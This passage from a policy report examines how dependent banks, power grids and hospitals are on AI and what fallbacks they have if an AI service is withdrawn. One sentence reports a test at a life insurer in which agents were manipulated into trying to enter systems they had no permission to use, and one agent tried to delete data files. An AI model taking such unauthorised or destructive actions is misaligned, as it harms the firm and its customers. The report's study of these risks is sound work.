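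How far trading appears to depend on AI varies with the definition of AI. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on a Financial Times report. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) also describes autonomous trading by AI as limited. Yet the FSB draft lists algorithmic and high-frequency trading among current uses of AI, and nobody approves each order in high-frequency trading. Most likely, the four firms mean generative models and agents, while the FSB includes the predictive models that trading firms have used for years.

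Regulators worry mainly that AI in markets might act badly, which is a different problem from firms losing access to it. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has examined how agents at different firms could amplify market swings by responding to similar information. A trading firm that loses a model can often stop trading and wait, which may cost it a lot of money without harming anyone else. But if many of the firms that stand ready to buy and sell withdrew at once, other investors might be unable to trade at a reasonable price.

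Insurers are using AI more to handle claims, spot fraud and underwrite policies. Predictive models can estimate the cost of a claim or the chance that it is fraudulent, and generative models can read the documents that customers send. In 2024, general insurance was among the areas where highly material uses of AI were most common. The FSB draft reports that AI is gradually replacing or complementing insurers' older rule-based systems. Insurers that have switched off their old rules depend more on AI than those that run both, because they no longer have a ready substitute and may need weeks to restore one.

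Customer service uses more generative AI. In the 2026 survey, 16% of the firms that answered in full used agents for automated communication with customers, or 34% including planned deployments. Losing an agent that answers questions about opening hours would do little harm, but a bank would need to replace an agent that takes reports of stolen cards within minutes of losing it.

Financial firms probably use frontier models most for software maintenance. Operations and IT has the largest share of AI systems, and coding agents are among the most widely deployed types. A coding agent may suggest a change for an engineer to approve, or make routine changes within set rules. If the service were withdrawn, software already in use would keep running, and the main effect would be slower repairs and upgrades.

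### What firms must have in place if AI fails

UK rules already include a measure close to the tolerable outage. Banks, insurers, payment companies and the largest investment firms must identify their important business services and set an impact tolerance for each, which is the most disruption the service can suffer before it causes intolerable harm to customers or threatens the firm, the market or the financial system. Firms must express the tolerance as a length of time, and may add other measures, such as the number of customers affected. Since 31 March 2025, they have had to be able to stay within their tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios.

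The rules apply whatever causes the disruption, so a bank can't excuse a long outage by pointing out that a supplier withdrew its AI. Firms must also map the people, technology and other resources that each service needs, which should reveal any AI among them.

An impact tolerance applies to a whole service, so an assessor can't copy it directly into the dependence test. Suppose a bank has set a tolerance of 24 hours for its payments service and uses a hosted model to check payments before release. If the bank would need six hours to clear the backlog after the checks resumed, the tolerable outage for the checks is 18 hours. Restoring them in 20 hours would appear to meet the service's tolerance, but the last payments would go out two hours too late.

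The tolerances also have limits as evidence. Firms generally don't publish them, and report the tests behind them only to their boards and regulators. Firms have some freedom to choose their test scenarios. A bank that has tested the loss of a data centre may learn little about losing a model, since a second data centre doesn't help if the supplier has switched the model off everywhere.

After a committee of MPs called for AI-specific stress tests, Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, replied in April 2026 that the Bank was working to include AI scenarios in cyber and operational tests (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026). An AI taskforce of industry and public authorities had already published two scenarios for firms to use, both about attackers who use new AI technologies. A service withdrawal would need a separate scenario,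 in which a model that a bank relies on stops responding even though nobody has attacked the bank and all its own systems work.

Breeden also reported evidence that financial firms were not yet using generative AI or agents in ways that would pose systemic risk, although the risks could increase rapidly. By November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) gave a somewhat stronger warning that advances in frontier AI were making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability and deepening links between firms through common technologies and providers. Neither document estimates how long services could continue without those providers.

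Firms that buy AI remain responsible for their own contingency plans. Wraight notes that the Treasury's designation of four cloud companies as critical suppliers doesn't change that. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, also expects exit plans for important outsourcing, including plans for a supplier's sudden failure. Whether an AI tool needs such a plan depends partly on how the firm classifies it. A bank could have a detailed plan for leaving its cloud provider and none for leaving a small software company whose product relies on a frontier model.

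The FSB's 12 voluntary practices are more specific about AI. Four cover governance across the organisation, and eight cover individual uses of AI, from the first risk assessment to supplier management. The twelfth practice comes closest to addressing fallback. In its summary of the June draft, the FSB asks firms to manage suppliers with attention to "supply chain and concentration risks, and business continuity". Under the eleventh, firms would include AI-related cyber and technology scenarios in their exercises. Under the tenth, people would oversee AI to a degree that reflects its risks and autonomy, which may help preserve the skills needed for manual work.

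The FSB calls the practices a menu and allows smaller or simpler firms to apply only the relevant ones. This is sensible for a credit union with one chatbot, but it also lets a bank say it follows the practices without having rehearsed a switch to manual work. The law firm Skadden, in its guide to the draft, *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), still expects the practices to influence supervisors. If that happens, supervisors could turn the draft's general reference to business continuity into a request for test results.

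One of the FSB's case studies suggests that such tests could underestimate the time needed to restore a function by hand. DIGIT reports that testers at a large life insurer found they could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use, and that one agent tried to delete data files. If a firm shuts down an agent after a similar incident in live operation, it may have to restore its data before staff can take over, a step that isn't needed in a drill where the agent stops without causing damage.

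In October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services*, a set of examples of good practice and areas for improvement. The examples come from its supervision, its contacts with industry and its AI Lab, where firms can test AI with the regulator's support. They do not have the force of rules. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports lawyers' warnings that the FCA could pursue AI failings it has detected at more than 200 firms.

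Written policies are much more common than checks on how systems perform. In the 2026 survey, 94% of the firms that answered in full had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but DIGIT reports that only around half did ongoing monitoring, and a similar share reviewed their systems periodically. If so many firms don't regularly review the AI systems they use, it seems unlikely that most have rehearsed removing them.

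### Which financial uses of AI have a known fallback

Outsiders can sometimes see a fallback when people or conventional software already do the work. Tested restoration times are much harder to find. The table below sorts the main functions by the public evidence for a fallback. The third column gives the most likely replacement, though a particular firm may not have kept it.

| Integration | Usual kind of model | Likely replacement | Public evidence of a fallback |
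|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding trades | Predictive for automated trading; generative as an adviser | Traders, or a pause in trading | Documented for generative AI at four large firms, where people still decide |
| Starting payments | Mostly conventional software | None needed at most firms | Documented for agents: at least 91% of firms in the full UK survey neither use them for this nor plan to within a year |
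| Scoring card payments for fraud | Predictive | Older rules or a second model | No manual fallback at full volume; software fallback unknown |
| Investigating money-laundering alerts | Predictive, sometimes with generative tools | Investigators working from simpler rules | Cannot be judged |
| Approving credit | Predictive | Underwriters or an older scorecard | Cannot be judged, especially at small lenders |
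| Handling insurance claims | Predictive and generative | Claims staff or older rules | Cannot be judged |
| Serving customers | Increasingly generative | Call-centre staff | Cannot be judged |
| Maintaining software | Generative, often frontier | Engineers | Cannot be judged |

Card fraud scoring is the clearest case in which people could not take over from AI. A bank that handles five million card payments a day would need more than 10,000 clerks working eight-hour shifts to check them all, at one minute per payment. It would have to use older rules, a second model or looser checks instead. But most fraud models would keep running if frontier AI were halted.

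The evidence on payments and trades is better but narrow. It shows that few firms let agents take the final step of sending money or buying shares. A bank could still need a generative model earlier in the process, for example to read corporate customers' instructions, and its staff might be unable to keep up without it.

Software maintenance is the most important gap. If an AI service is withdrawn, banks can usually postpone routine changes for weeks, but they may have only a few hours to fix a fault that stops payments overnight, and the engineers on duty may be used to having an agent search the code for them. How long the fix would take without the agent probably varies a lot between banks, and depends on whether the people who wrote the older systems still work there.

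## Measuring AI in electricity and other energy operations

A power grid may have only seconds to correct a large shortfall, because it stores little electricity, whereas a bank may have hours to repair a fault in its payments software. Grids may still be less vulnerable to the loss of an AI model than this suggests, because people and conventional software carry out most of the tasks that leave the least time for recovery. AI is most common in the forecasts they work from.

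### How a control room balances supply and demand

North American grids run at a frequency of 60 cycles a second. When customers draw more power than plants produce, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. If it falls too far, plants disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse and can cause a blackout.

Grid operators prevent this in stages:

1. The day before, they forecast demand for each hour, along with wind and solar output, and decide which other plants to start. Some plants need many hours to warm up, so this decision can't wait.
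2. About every five minutes, dispatch software calculates how much each plant should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost without overloading any power line.
3. Every few seconds, automatic generation control raises or lowers the output of selected plants to correct the remaining error.
4. If a plant fails suddenly, others sense the fall in frequency and increase their output by themselves.

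Operators also keep reserves, meaning plants or batteries that can supply more power at short notice, in case the forecast is wrong or a plant breaks down.

Control room staff must also make sure the grid could survive the next fault. Contingency analysis software simulates the failure of lines, transformers and plants, one at a time, and shows which failures would overload other equipment. Staff can then change power flows before anything breaks.

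People take most control actions on the transmission grid, apart from those handled by automatic generation control and a few similar systems, according to *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (2024), a US national laboratory report by Anderson, Kincic and colleagues. Operators in the control room switch equipment remotely or call a field crew, who may drive to a substation and turn a crank. Many operators used to work on line crews or run reactors on navy ships. They tend to be sceptical of new technology and expect their tools to be extremely consistent, which may slow AI adoption in control rooms more than any rule does.

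### Where AI fits in

The table below shows where AI enters this work. The times are rough and vary between grids.

| Task | Time available | Main tool today | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting small imbalances | Seconds | Automatic control | Little or none |
| Setting plants' output | About 5 minutes | Mathematical optimisation | Supplies forecasts |
| Handling alarms | Minutes | Operators and rule-based software | Assistants, mostly experimental |
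| Checking that the grid could survive a fault | Up to 30 minutes | Physics simulation | Mostly experimental |
| Forecasting demand, wind and solar | Hours to a day | Predictive models and statistics | Often the main tool |
| Planning when to take lines and plants out of service | Days to months | Planning staff and simulation | Pilots |
| Inspecting and maintaining equipment | Weeks to months | Engineers and field crews | Analyses images and ranks repairs |

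Forecasting is the most established use of AI in energy operations. To forecast wind or solar power, a model trained on past weather and output uses the weather forecast to estimate how much each site will produce. Some operators now also forecast quantities that hardly mattered ten years ago. ERCOT, which manages about 90% of electricity demand in Texas, describes two tools for this in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). One predicts how much energy the state's batteries will hold, and the other predicts demand from large customers that can change their power use at short notice. Both forecast from two hours to a week ahead and average the results of seven kinds of model, with a separate neural network for some extreme weather.

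Utilities use AI in the most varied ways in maintenance and field work. New York's utilities use it for inspections, outage modelling and customer service, according to *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026). The New York Power Authority has used it to analyse drone data and decide where to cut back vegetation. Losing such a tool would usually delay work that can wait for weeks. Losing an outage model would be more serious during a storm, when a utility uses it to decide where to send repair crews that night.

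Some of this software is conventional, though people often describe all of it as AI. Automatic generation control applies a fixed formula to measurements of frequency and power flow. Dispatch software solves an optimisation problem using plants' prices and physical limits, and contingency analysis solves the equations for power flow through a network. None of these needs to learn from past data. An assessor can therefore ask whether anyone trained the software on examples. If nobody did, a halt to AI would not affect it directly, however automated it is.

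Machine learning may eventually take over some of this conventional work. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research body that works with utilities, ran a competition to test whether AI could speed up unit commitment, the calculation that decides which plants to start. Entrants worked with realistic scenarios based on the Irish grid, according to a March webinar (EPRI, 2026). ERCOT lists a similar idea as a possible future use, because its current calculations are so slow that staff must limit how many situations they study in real time. If operators came to rely on the faster method and retired the slower one, a task that never used AI could come to depend on it.

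### What the published lists count

Several organizations have surveyed AI in grid operations, but their surveys mostly describe what AI could do. An assessor who counts every use they mention will greatly overstate how much control rooms use AI.

ERCOT's paper describes two forecasting tools as working systems and a third tool, for finding errors in market prices, as still in development. It also lists 14 potential uses of machine learning and four areas where language models might help. Counting all of these would give 21 uses, although ERCOT had only two in operation. The paper's summary refers to the price tool as already deployed, but the paper later explains that ERCOT still uses a rule-based method for that job. A survey that relied on the summary would wrongly record the tool as in use.

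The two working tools may not be all the AI that ERCOT relies on, either. Grid operators commonly buy wind and solar forecasts from specialist firms, and an operator may leave those firms' models off its own list.

For *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, a working group of CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, surveyed 109 participants in 26 countries, of whom 58 were grid operators. It asked where they were using or considering AI, so a positive answer could mean either a working system or an idea. The group then studied five uses in detail: forecasting renewable energy, assessing whether the grid would stay stable after a fault, handling alarms, visual inspection and managing congested lines. It chose these partly for their maturity and partly because the industry was interested in them, so they are a good guide to where AI may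 matter, but not to how common it is. The survey ran from late 2022 to early 2023, too early to capture most language-model tools.

NERC, which sets binding reliability standards for North American grids, published a non-binding white paper on AI in real-time operations in November 2024. PJM's report on its own trials, *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), concludes that AI has enormous potential that "will not be fully realized overnight". In 2026, Khan listed outage planning, forecasting and transformer health among the things AI tools "can" improve for PJM and its members. The only tool he described as already in use was HyperQ, which PJM deployed with Google's Tapestry project.

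The most useful count so far may come from New York. On 17 September 2026 the state's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to file an inventory of all their uses of AI within 60 days. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that utilities must also disclose their AI policies and procedures, and that the regulators cited risk in a "growing dependency". The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) reports that the utilities will then file twice a year, and calls the move one of the first of its kind in the country. None of the financial authorities that the FSB surveyed collects data that often.

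One weakness of the New York inventory as a measure of dependence is its definition of an AI system, which covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people have set. Read literally, this definition includes dispatch software and automatic generation control, which some utilities may report and others may not. The commission could fix this by having utilities mark which systems were trained on data and which of those are language models.

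The second weakness is that the order covers utilities, while a separate organisation, the New York Independent System Operator, balances the state's grid. The inventories may therefore include a lot about inspections and call centres but little about the control room where a failure would spread fastest. The commission could also ask utilities how long they could manage without each system in the inventories and what would replace it. The twice-yearly reports would be a good place for these questions, because the utilities will have identified the systems by then.

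Some utilities may struggle to say whether their staff could have made a decision without AI, because they don't know what the AI contributed to it. An expert told Wilden that most utilities would be unable to retrace an AI system's steps or explain the reasons for them.

### Language models in control rooms

A storm can set off more than a thousand alarms an hour in a control room, and a few faults may cause most of them. This is one of the main problems developers hope language models can solve. The best-known attempt is eGridGPT, from the US government's National Laboratory of the Rockies, formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory. Choi, Jain and colleagues introduced it as a research project in *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (2024).

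eGridGPT combines a language model with a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid. Kroposki, a director at the laboratory, describes how its alarm tool would work in *Generative AI for Grid Operations*. An operator asks it to examine a group of alarms. It looks through the alarm records, finds the relevant operating instructions and runs simulations. It then proposes steps such as rerunning a power flow study, each of which the operator accepts or rejects. The simulation matters because a language model can suggest an action that sounds plausible but would overload a line. The laboratory also wants to automate studies of planned outages, with a target of 1,000 scenarios in 30 minutes.

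In the June 2026 presentation *Control Room of the Future*, the project's engineering lead still described several obstacles to adoption (Choi, 2026): confidentiality agreements keep grid data out of AI training, existing grid software can't use the chips AI runs best on, and AI may face extreme events unlike any in its training data. The Department of Energy funds the alarm tool, which runs on local computers. Nothing in the presentation suggests that a grid operator uses it every day.

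EPRI has built a similar assistant called aLLarMa, which answers questions in plain English about alarms and the state of the network. It keeps operational data separate from the language model, which EPRI believes eliminates hallucinations. This is a strong claim, and a control room should test it before relying on the tool. aLLarMa recently began suggesting basic actions, which would make any errors more serious. Anyone can try it on a public demonstration site.

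Another EPRI tool, Raphson, helps engineers with planning studies. The engineer sets an objective and approves a plan, and a group of AI agents then runs the simulations and writes a report. Raphson can use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, or a model on the engineer's own computer. This makes the model much easier to replace, because the connections to grid data and simulation software can stay the same. If providers withdrew their services, the local model might be the only one left. A utility could switch off the hosted models and find out in an afternoon whether the local one does the work well enough.

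California's outage-planning pilot, Genie, is closer to regular use. In July 2025, the grid operator's staff were testing its four agents one at a time, partly with invented cases. Latitude Media reported that they aimed to integrate the pilot with the operator's systems by December. OATI's announcement described Genie as a pilot that the grid operator would use to evaluate the technology. No clear public sign has emerged since then that outage planning relies on it.

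| Tool | Purpose | Where the model runs | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| eGridGPT and its alarm tool | Interpret alarms, run simulations, recommend actions | On site | Research |
| aLLarMa | Answer questions about alarms and the network | On site, or private cloud with access to frontier models | Public demonstration |
| Raphson | Run planning studies | On site or hosted, including frontier models | Research trials |
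| Genie | Review requests to take equipment out of service | OATI's data centres | Pilot; daily use not established |
| HyperQ | Review applications from new power plants | Not clear; supplied with Google's Tapestry | In use |

The only tool in the table clearly in regular use handles applications, where a delay of a few days does little harm. ERCOT's latest AI project is also in planning. It is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for connecting new customers and plants, according to Walton (2026) in *Machine Learning Curves*.

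This could change fairly quickly. The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time, as Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*. An assessor should repeat the measurement at least once a year and look for tools that have moved from planning offices into control rooms.

### What the rules require when a tool fails

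Grid rules are unusually helpful to an assessor because they set public time limits, whereas UK banks generally do not publish their impact tolerances. Three of NERC's limits are particularly relevant.

The first requires a transmission operator to make sure that someone assesses the grid's reliability at least every 30 minutes, using tools such as contingency analysis. Anderson and colleagues found that operators do this about every five minutes. If one run fails, staff have up to 25 minutes to repair the model and try again before they break the rule. They may also get the assessment from another organisation. If an operator built AI into this process, the AI's tolerable outage would be at most 30 minutes.

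The second limit applies when the grid is already in danger. Exceeding some operating limits could cause blackouts across a region. Under the definition in NERC's glossary, operators have at most 30 minutes to bring the grid back within such a limit, and they must cut off some customers if nothing else works. A tool that helps them choose what to do would have to be replaceable within minutes. At present, operators would fall back on experience and written procedures, which they already use alongside their software.

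The third covers the loss of a whole control centre. NERC requires operators to have a plan for getting backup facilities fully working within two hours, and to test it every year. The United States has about 140 primary and backup transmission control centres, according to Choi and colleagues. A backup centre with its own copy of a forecasting model would help if a fire destroyed the computers that normally run it. It would not help if both centres used a hosted model and the supplier withdrew it.

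NERC's rules also require the people who run the grid in real time to hold its certification, and these operators still make the decisions, whatever a tool recommends. Field crews can operate equipment by hand if remote control fails, as crews in Ukraine did after a cyberattack in 2015. But running a grid is a different skill from forecasting tomorrow's demand without the usual model, and a separate team that needs no certificate often does the forecasting.

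Like the UK rules for banks, these standards apply regardless of what causes a failure. But they don't specifically require anyone to rehearse the loss of an AI service, so an operator may comply with all of them without ever having switched off its forecasting model.

NERC's cyber security rules make it hard to run systems in a cloud if their loss or misuse would harm the grid within 15 minutes. Sources disagree on how hard. Kroposki summarizes the rules as "Currently, no cloud service allowed", while ERCOT describes a limited ability to use cloud services and suggests that NERC may need to revise its definitions. Either way, the systems that can tolerate only the shortest outages are the least likely to rely on a hosted frontier model. The rules are probably the strongest protection that North American grids have against the withdrawal of an AI service, although NERC wrote them to keep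 out attackers.

If NERC loosened the rules to let operators use better AI, it would weaken that protection. NERC could keep most of the protection by requiring a local substitute for any hosted model used in a control room. Forecasting and outage planning often fall outside the 15-minute definition, so operators are likely to use hosted models for those tasks first.

### Losing an AI forecast, step by step

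Suppose the AI model that forecasts demand for a grid stops working one morning. The grid's demand averages 15,000 megawatts, and the model's average error was 1.8%, the target that ISO New England sets for most of the year. The other numbers in this example are invented.

For the first few hours, almost nothing changes. The model's last forecast covers the next seven days, so the control room still has figures for today and tomorrow. These figures slowly become less accurate as the weather forecast changes. Staff can compare them with actual demand every few minutes and correct them by hand, and automatic generation control still handles small errors.

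By the afternoon, staff have to decide which plants to start for the next day. They switch to an older statistical model with an average error of 3%, which raises the average miss from 270 to 450 megawatts.

Operators compensate by holding larger reserves. If the operator's policy is to keep three times the average error in reserve, it now needs 1,350 megawatts instead of 810. (This example leaves out the reserves that operators also keep in case a large plant fails.) At $10 per megawatt for each hour, the extra 540 megawatts cost about $130,000 a day. Customers eventually pay for this, but they don't lose power. On most days, then, an AI forecast saves money but isn't needed for reliability.

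Reliability suffers when the operator can't get the extra reserves. On a very hot evening or in a winter storm, nearly every plant may already be running, leaving only 1,000 megawatts available, for example.

| | AI forecast | Older forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 1.8% | 3% |
| Average error in megawatts | 270 | 450 |
| Reserves needed under the policy | 810 | 1,350 |
| Chance that demand exceeds the forecast by more than 1,000 megawatts in a given hour | About 0.2% | About 4% |

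The last row assumes that errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Losing the AI model makes a shortage in any given hour roughly 25 times as likely. In a shortage, the operator could first import power from its neighbours or ask large customers to use less. If those measures failed, it would have to disconnect some customers in turn to protect the rest of the grid.

The true risk in extreme weather is probably higher than the table suggests, because large forecast errors are more common than a bell curve implies and often last for several hours. During extreme cold in Texas in February 2021, demand reached 69 gigawatts. Kroposki gives the state's typical winter peak as 57 gigawatts and its extreme winter peak as 67, so a fallback that assumed a typical peak would have been 12 gigawatts too low. The blackouts that followed happened mainly because many power plants and gas supplies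 failed in the cold, but a poor forecast would have left even less time to prepare.

The dependence test should therefore use the tolerable outage for the worst week of the year. A grid might manage for weeks with the older forecast in mild weather, but before a storm the tolerable outage may be only the few hours left until staff choose which plants will run the next day. An operator that runs its old model every day alongside the new one can switch within minutes and would pass the test comfortably. If an operator stopped maintaining its old model five years ago, the old model may not account for the solar panels customers have installed since, and its error may be far above 3%.

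Newer forecasts may have no older version to fall back on. Few people have long experience of predicting when thousands of megawatts of batteries will charge or when a data centre will cut its demand. If ERCOT lost these forecasts, staff could still see what batteries and large customers were doing at the time, but they might have to plan for the worst case that evening and hold more reserves. To measure the increase, ERCOT could run a training shift without the forecasts and compare the reserves staff chose with those they would normally hold.

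A halt to frontier AI would leave most of today's forecasting models running, so the loss in this example would usually come from a technical fault or a cyberattack. Forecasting could become more exposed if utilities buy it as a service from large AI companies. Utility Dive reports that Santee Cooper, a utility in South Carolina, is working with Google to shift to AI-driven forecasting. An assessor would need to know whether that forecast runs on Google's computers, whether it uses a frontier model, and whether the utility still maintains its previous method.

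## Measuring AI in hospitals

Generative AI has spread much further in US hospitals than in grid control rooms. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025 and 69% used predictive AI. Their figures come from the American Hospital Association's annual survey, which is much larger than the surveys of banks and grid operators.

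### What hospitals use AI for

The percentages below are from Richwine and colleagues. The last column is an estimate based on how vendors usually supply such tools, and individual products differ.

| Use | Share of hospitals, 2025 | Usual kind of model | Where it probably runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking notes during visits | 73% | Generative | Vendor's cloud, often with a hosted language model |
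| Predicting inpatients' risks, such as sepsis | 70% | Predictive | Computers of the hospital or the company that supplies its health records |
| Helping to read medical images | 55% | Predictive | Scanner, hospital server or vendor's cloud |
| Scheduling | 53% | Predictive | Same as risk scores |
| Simplifying or automating billing | 53% | Predictive | Same as risk scores, or a billing company's cloud |
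| Suggesting billing codes from patients' records | 45% | Generative | Vendor's cloud |
| Drafting messages to patients | 42% | Generative | Hosted language model, usually supplied through the health record system |
| Writing requests for insurance approval | 30% | Generative | Vendor's cloud |

Most risk scores and most image-reading tools would keep running during a halt to frontier AI. A risk score usually runs alongside the health record system because it uses data that staff have already entered there. An image-reading tool in a vendor's cloud would stop if the vendor's service failed, but it normally uses a model that the vendor trained on scans for a single purpose.

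An AI scribe records the conversation between a doctor and a patient and drafts the clinical note. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* describes how Stanford's emergency department uses one. The doctor records the conversation with a phone app from Epic, the largest US supplier of hospital record systems. Microsoft's DAX Copilot then drafts the patient's history, the examination, the results and the plan. The draft appears in the record within minutes, and the doctor reviews it.

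Some hospitals also use AI to draft replies to questions that patients send through the hospital's website. A nurse or doctor then edits the draft. Among hospitals that use such tools, 77% get them only from the supplier of their patient record system.

Hospitals can usually tolerate longer outages of administrative tools. If a hospital lost its predictions of which patients would miss appointments, schedulers could go back to overbooking by a fixed amount. Staff can also choose billing codes themselves. But US insurers often require approval before an expensive treatment, so a backlog of approval requests could delay some patients' care as well as payment.

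It is hard to tell from a product's name whether it uses a frontier model. *Large Language Models in Surgery* lists Abridge, DAX Copilot and DeepScribe as note-takers that connect to the major record systems, and Epic and Oracle offer their own. A note-taker might combine speech recognition, a small model that the vendor trained and a frontier model from another company. As with insurers' claims software, the buyer may have to ask the vendor which models the product uses.

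### What the national surveys found

In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI, up from 66% in 2023, according to a data brief published in September 2025 by ONC, the US government's office for health information technology. The figures come from the American Hospital Association's technology survey, which ONC funds and which is sent to the chief executive of every US hospital. The percentages are based on 2,425 hospitals in 2023 and 2,080 in 2024, excluding federal hospitals and those that didn't know or left the question blank. About half of eligible hospitals replied in 2024, and ONC gave more weight to the kinds of hospital that were less likely to reply.

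In 2024, 86% of hospitals that belonged to a multi-hospital system used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. Ninety percent of hospitals with the leading supplier of record systems used predictive AI, compared with 50% of the others. ONC notes that decisions by whole systems explain some of the large changes in the survey. If a company with 40 hospitals switches on one sepsis score, the survey could count up to 40 more hospitals as users, but a single fault could later disable the score at all of them.

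ONC also defines predictive AI broadly, including older statistical formulas such as APACHE IV, which estimates an intensive-care patient's risk of death. Everson, Nong and Richwine's *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (2025) used the same 2024 survey but separated machine learning from these older formulas. It found that 52% of hospitals had machine learning in their record systems and another 16% had only the older formulas. Roughly a quarter of the hospitals behind the 71% figure therefore had no machine learning in their record systems.

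The 31.5% figure for generative AI also comes from their paper in JAMA Network Open. It is a weighted share of 2,174 hospitals, 762 of which used a large language model integrated with their health records. Hospitals that checked their predictive models thoroughly tended to adopt generative AI later. Those that tested most or all of their models for accuracy and bias, and monitored them in use, were 12 percentage points less likely to be using generative AI already, as opposed to planning to, than those that did only one of these things. Some early adopters may therefore know relatively little about how their tools perform. Everson and colleagues caution that their figures don't capture specific uses of AI or how heavily hospitals rely on them.

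In the 2025 survey, 2,203 hospitals gave usable answers. Richwine and colleagues describe the 77% for generative AI as more than double the 2024 rate, but the 2024 figure covers only AI integrated with the health record, while the 77% also includes AI outside it. The comparable 2025 figure is 61%, still almost double the 2024 rate.

Use of predictive AI integrated with the electronic health record (EHR) appears to have fallen over the same period, from 71% to 57%. Hospitals are unlikely to have removed that many risk scores in a year, and the two figures were measured differently. The association's 2024 question included apps that staff open from the record system, while its 2025 question covered only AI "integrated into your EHR". Richwine and colleagues also counted "don't know" as not using AI, whereas ONC excluded those answers.

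At least 107 hospitals also gave inconsistent answers in 2025. That year, 1,712 hospitals reported at least one predictive use of AI, but only 1,605 reported using predictive AI. The people who fill in the form may not know what kind of model each tool uses.

Early figures for 2026 come from a smaller survey of 120 health systems. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026) reports that 75% of them used at least one AI application, up from 59% in 2025. This is lower than the 81% of hospitals that reported any AI in the 2025 national survey, but the smaller survey counts health systems rather than individual hospitals, so a system with 40 hospitals counts once instead of up to 40 times.

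### What the survey form leaves out

The 2025 results come from the American Hospital Association's survey form, the *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025). The table compares the form's main questions on AI with what an assessor would need to know.

| Wording on the form | What hospitals report | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| "whether your hospital currently uses each of the following types of AI" | Yes, planned, no or don't know | Whether one clinic uses it or every ward does |
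| "currently applying any of the types of AI tools above" | Which of 16 listed uses apply, and whether the tool came from the record supplier | The share of patients or visits involved |
| "Who developed the AI tools" | Record supplier, third party, the hospital itself or public domain | The names of the supplier and the model, and where the model runs |
| "accountable for evaluating AI models" | An executive, committee, department or IT staff | Who would take over the work if the model stopped |

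The association also asks hospitals what share of their models they have checked for accuracy and bias. It does not ask how well staff perform without the models, or whether they have a fallback.

Hospitals' answers about who developed their AI can also be misleading. Among hospitals with generative AI, 29% reported using models they had developed themselves. Richwine and colleagues think this mostly means that hospitals adapted commercial models, for example by writing instructions for them. These tools could still stop working if the provider withdrew its service, as could the modified models that banks report as their own.

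The American Hospital Association (2026) expanded its 2026 survey to cover AI agents that complete tasks autonomously. It also added questions on whether certain tools, including sepsis alerts and software that flags bleeding on head scans, are "currently in routine use (i.e., not in piloting)". These questions should make it easier to separate trials from established tools. But it dropped the question about who developed the AI, so hospitals now report only whether each tool came from the supplier of their records system or from somewhere else.

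Three more questions would make the survey much more useful for measuring dependence:

- For what share of eligible patients or visits did staff use the tool last month?
- Which model does the tool use, and on whose computers does it run?
- When did staff last work without the tool, and how long did they take to reach their normal volume?

Data on AI note-takers show how much the question about share could matter. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) covers 8,581 doctors and other clinicians at five US academic medical centres between 2023 and 2025. All five centres could have reported on the association's form that they used AI for notes. But only 1,809 of the clinicians (21%) had received access to a note-taker, and only 577 (7%) were known to use it for at least half of their notes.

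The 7% figure is probably too low for today. Usage data were missing for 452 clinicians with access, and more clinicians have probably started using AI note-taking since. Mass General Brigham supplied 63% of the sample but had given access to few of its clinicians, while 45% had access at the other four centres. Even so, most doctors at a hospital that reports using AI note-taking may still write their notes themselves.

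European data have a similar gap. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026) examined notes that 1,295 clinicians in a European health system produced with AI. That is about 182 notes each, but an assessor would also need the total number of notes they wrote to know what share involved AI. Some of the paper's authors work for Tandem Health, which sells an AI note-taker.

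The software logged how clinicians edited the drafts, and these logs could still help to measure dependence. A doctor who rewrites most of each draft could probably manage without the tool. If a doctor accepts nearly every draft unchanged, the drafts may be excellent or the doctor may have stopped checking them. To find out which, the hospital would have to observe some visits where the doctor works without the tool.

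### Downtime plans and the rules behind them

Hospitals have long planned for downtime, when the health record system is unavailable. Typically, nurses record vital signs on paper, doctors write orders by hand, and staff look up recent information in a backup copy. Staff enter the paper notes into the system once it is working again. Many hospitals needed such plans during the CrowdStrike failure in July 2024.

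The main federal rule on this is part of HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Its Security Rule requires hospitals to have a contingency plan for their electronic health data. A summary by the Department of Health and Human Services, HHS (2018), lists what the plan must contain:

- a data backup plan;
- a disaster recovery plan for restoring lost data;
- an emergency mode operation plan, for continuing critical functions during the disruption.

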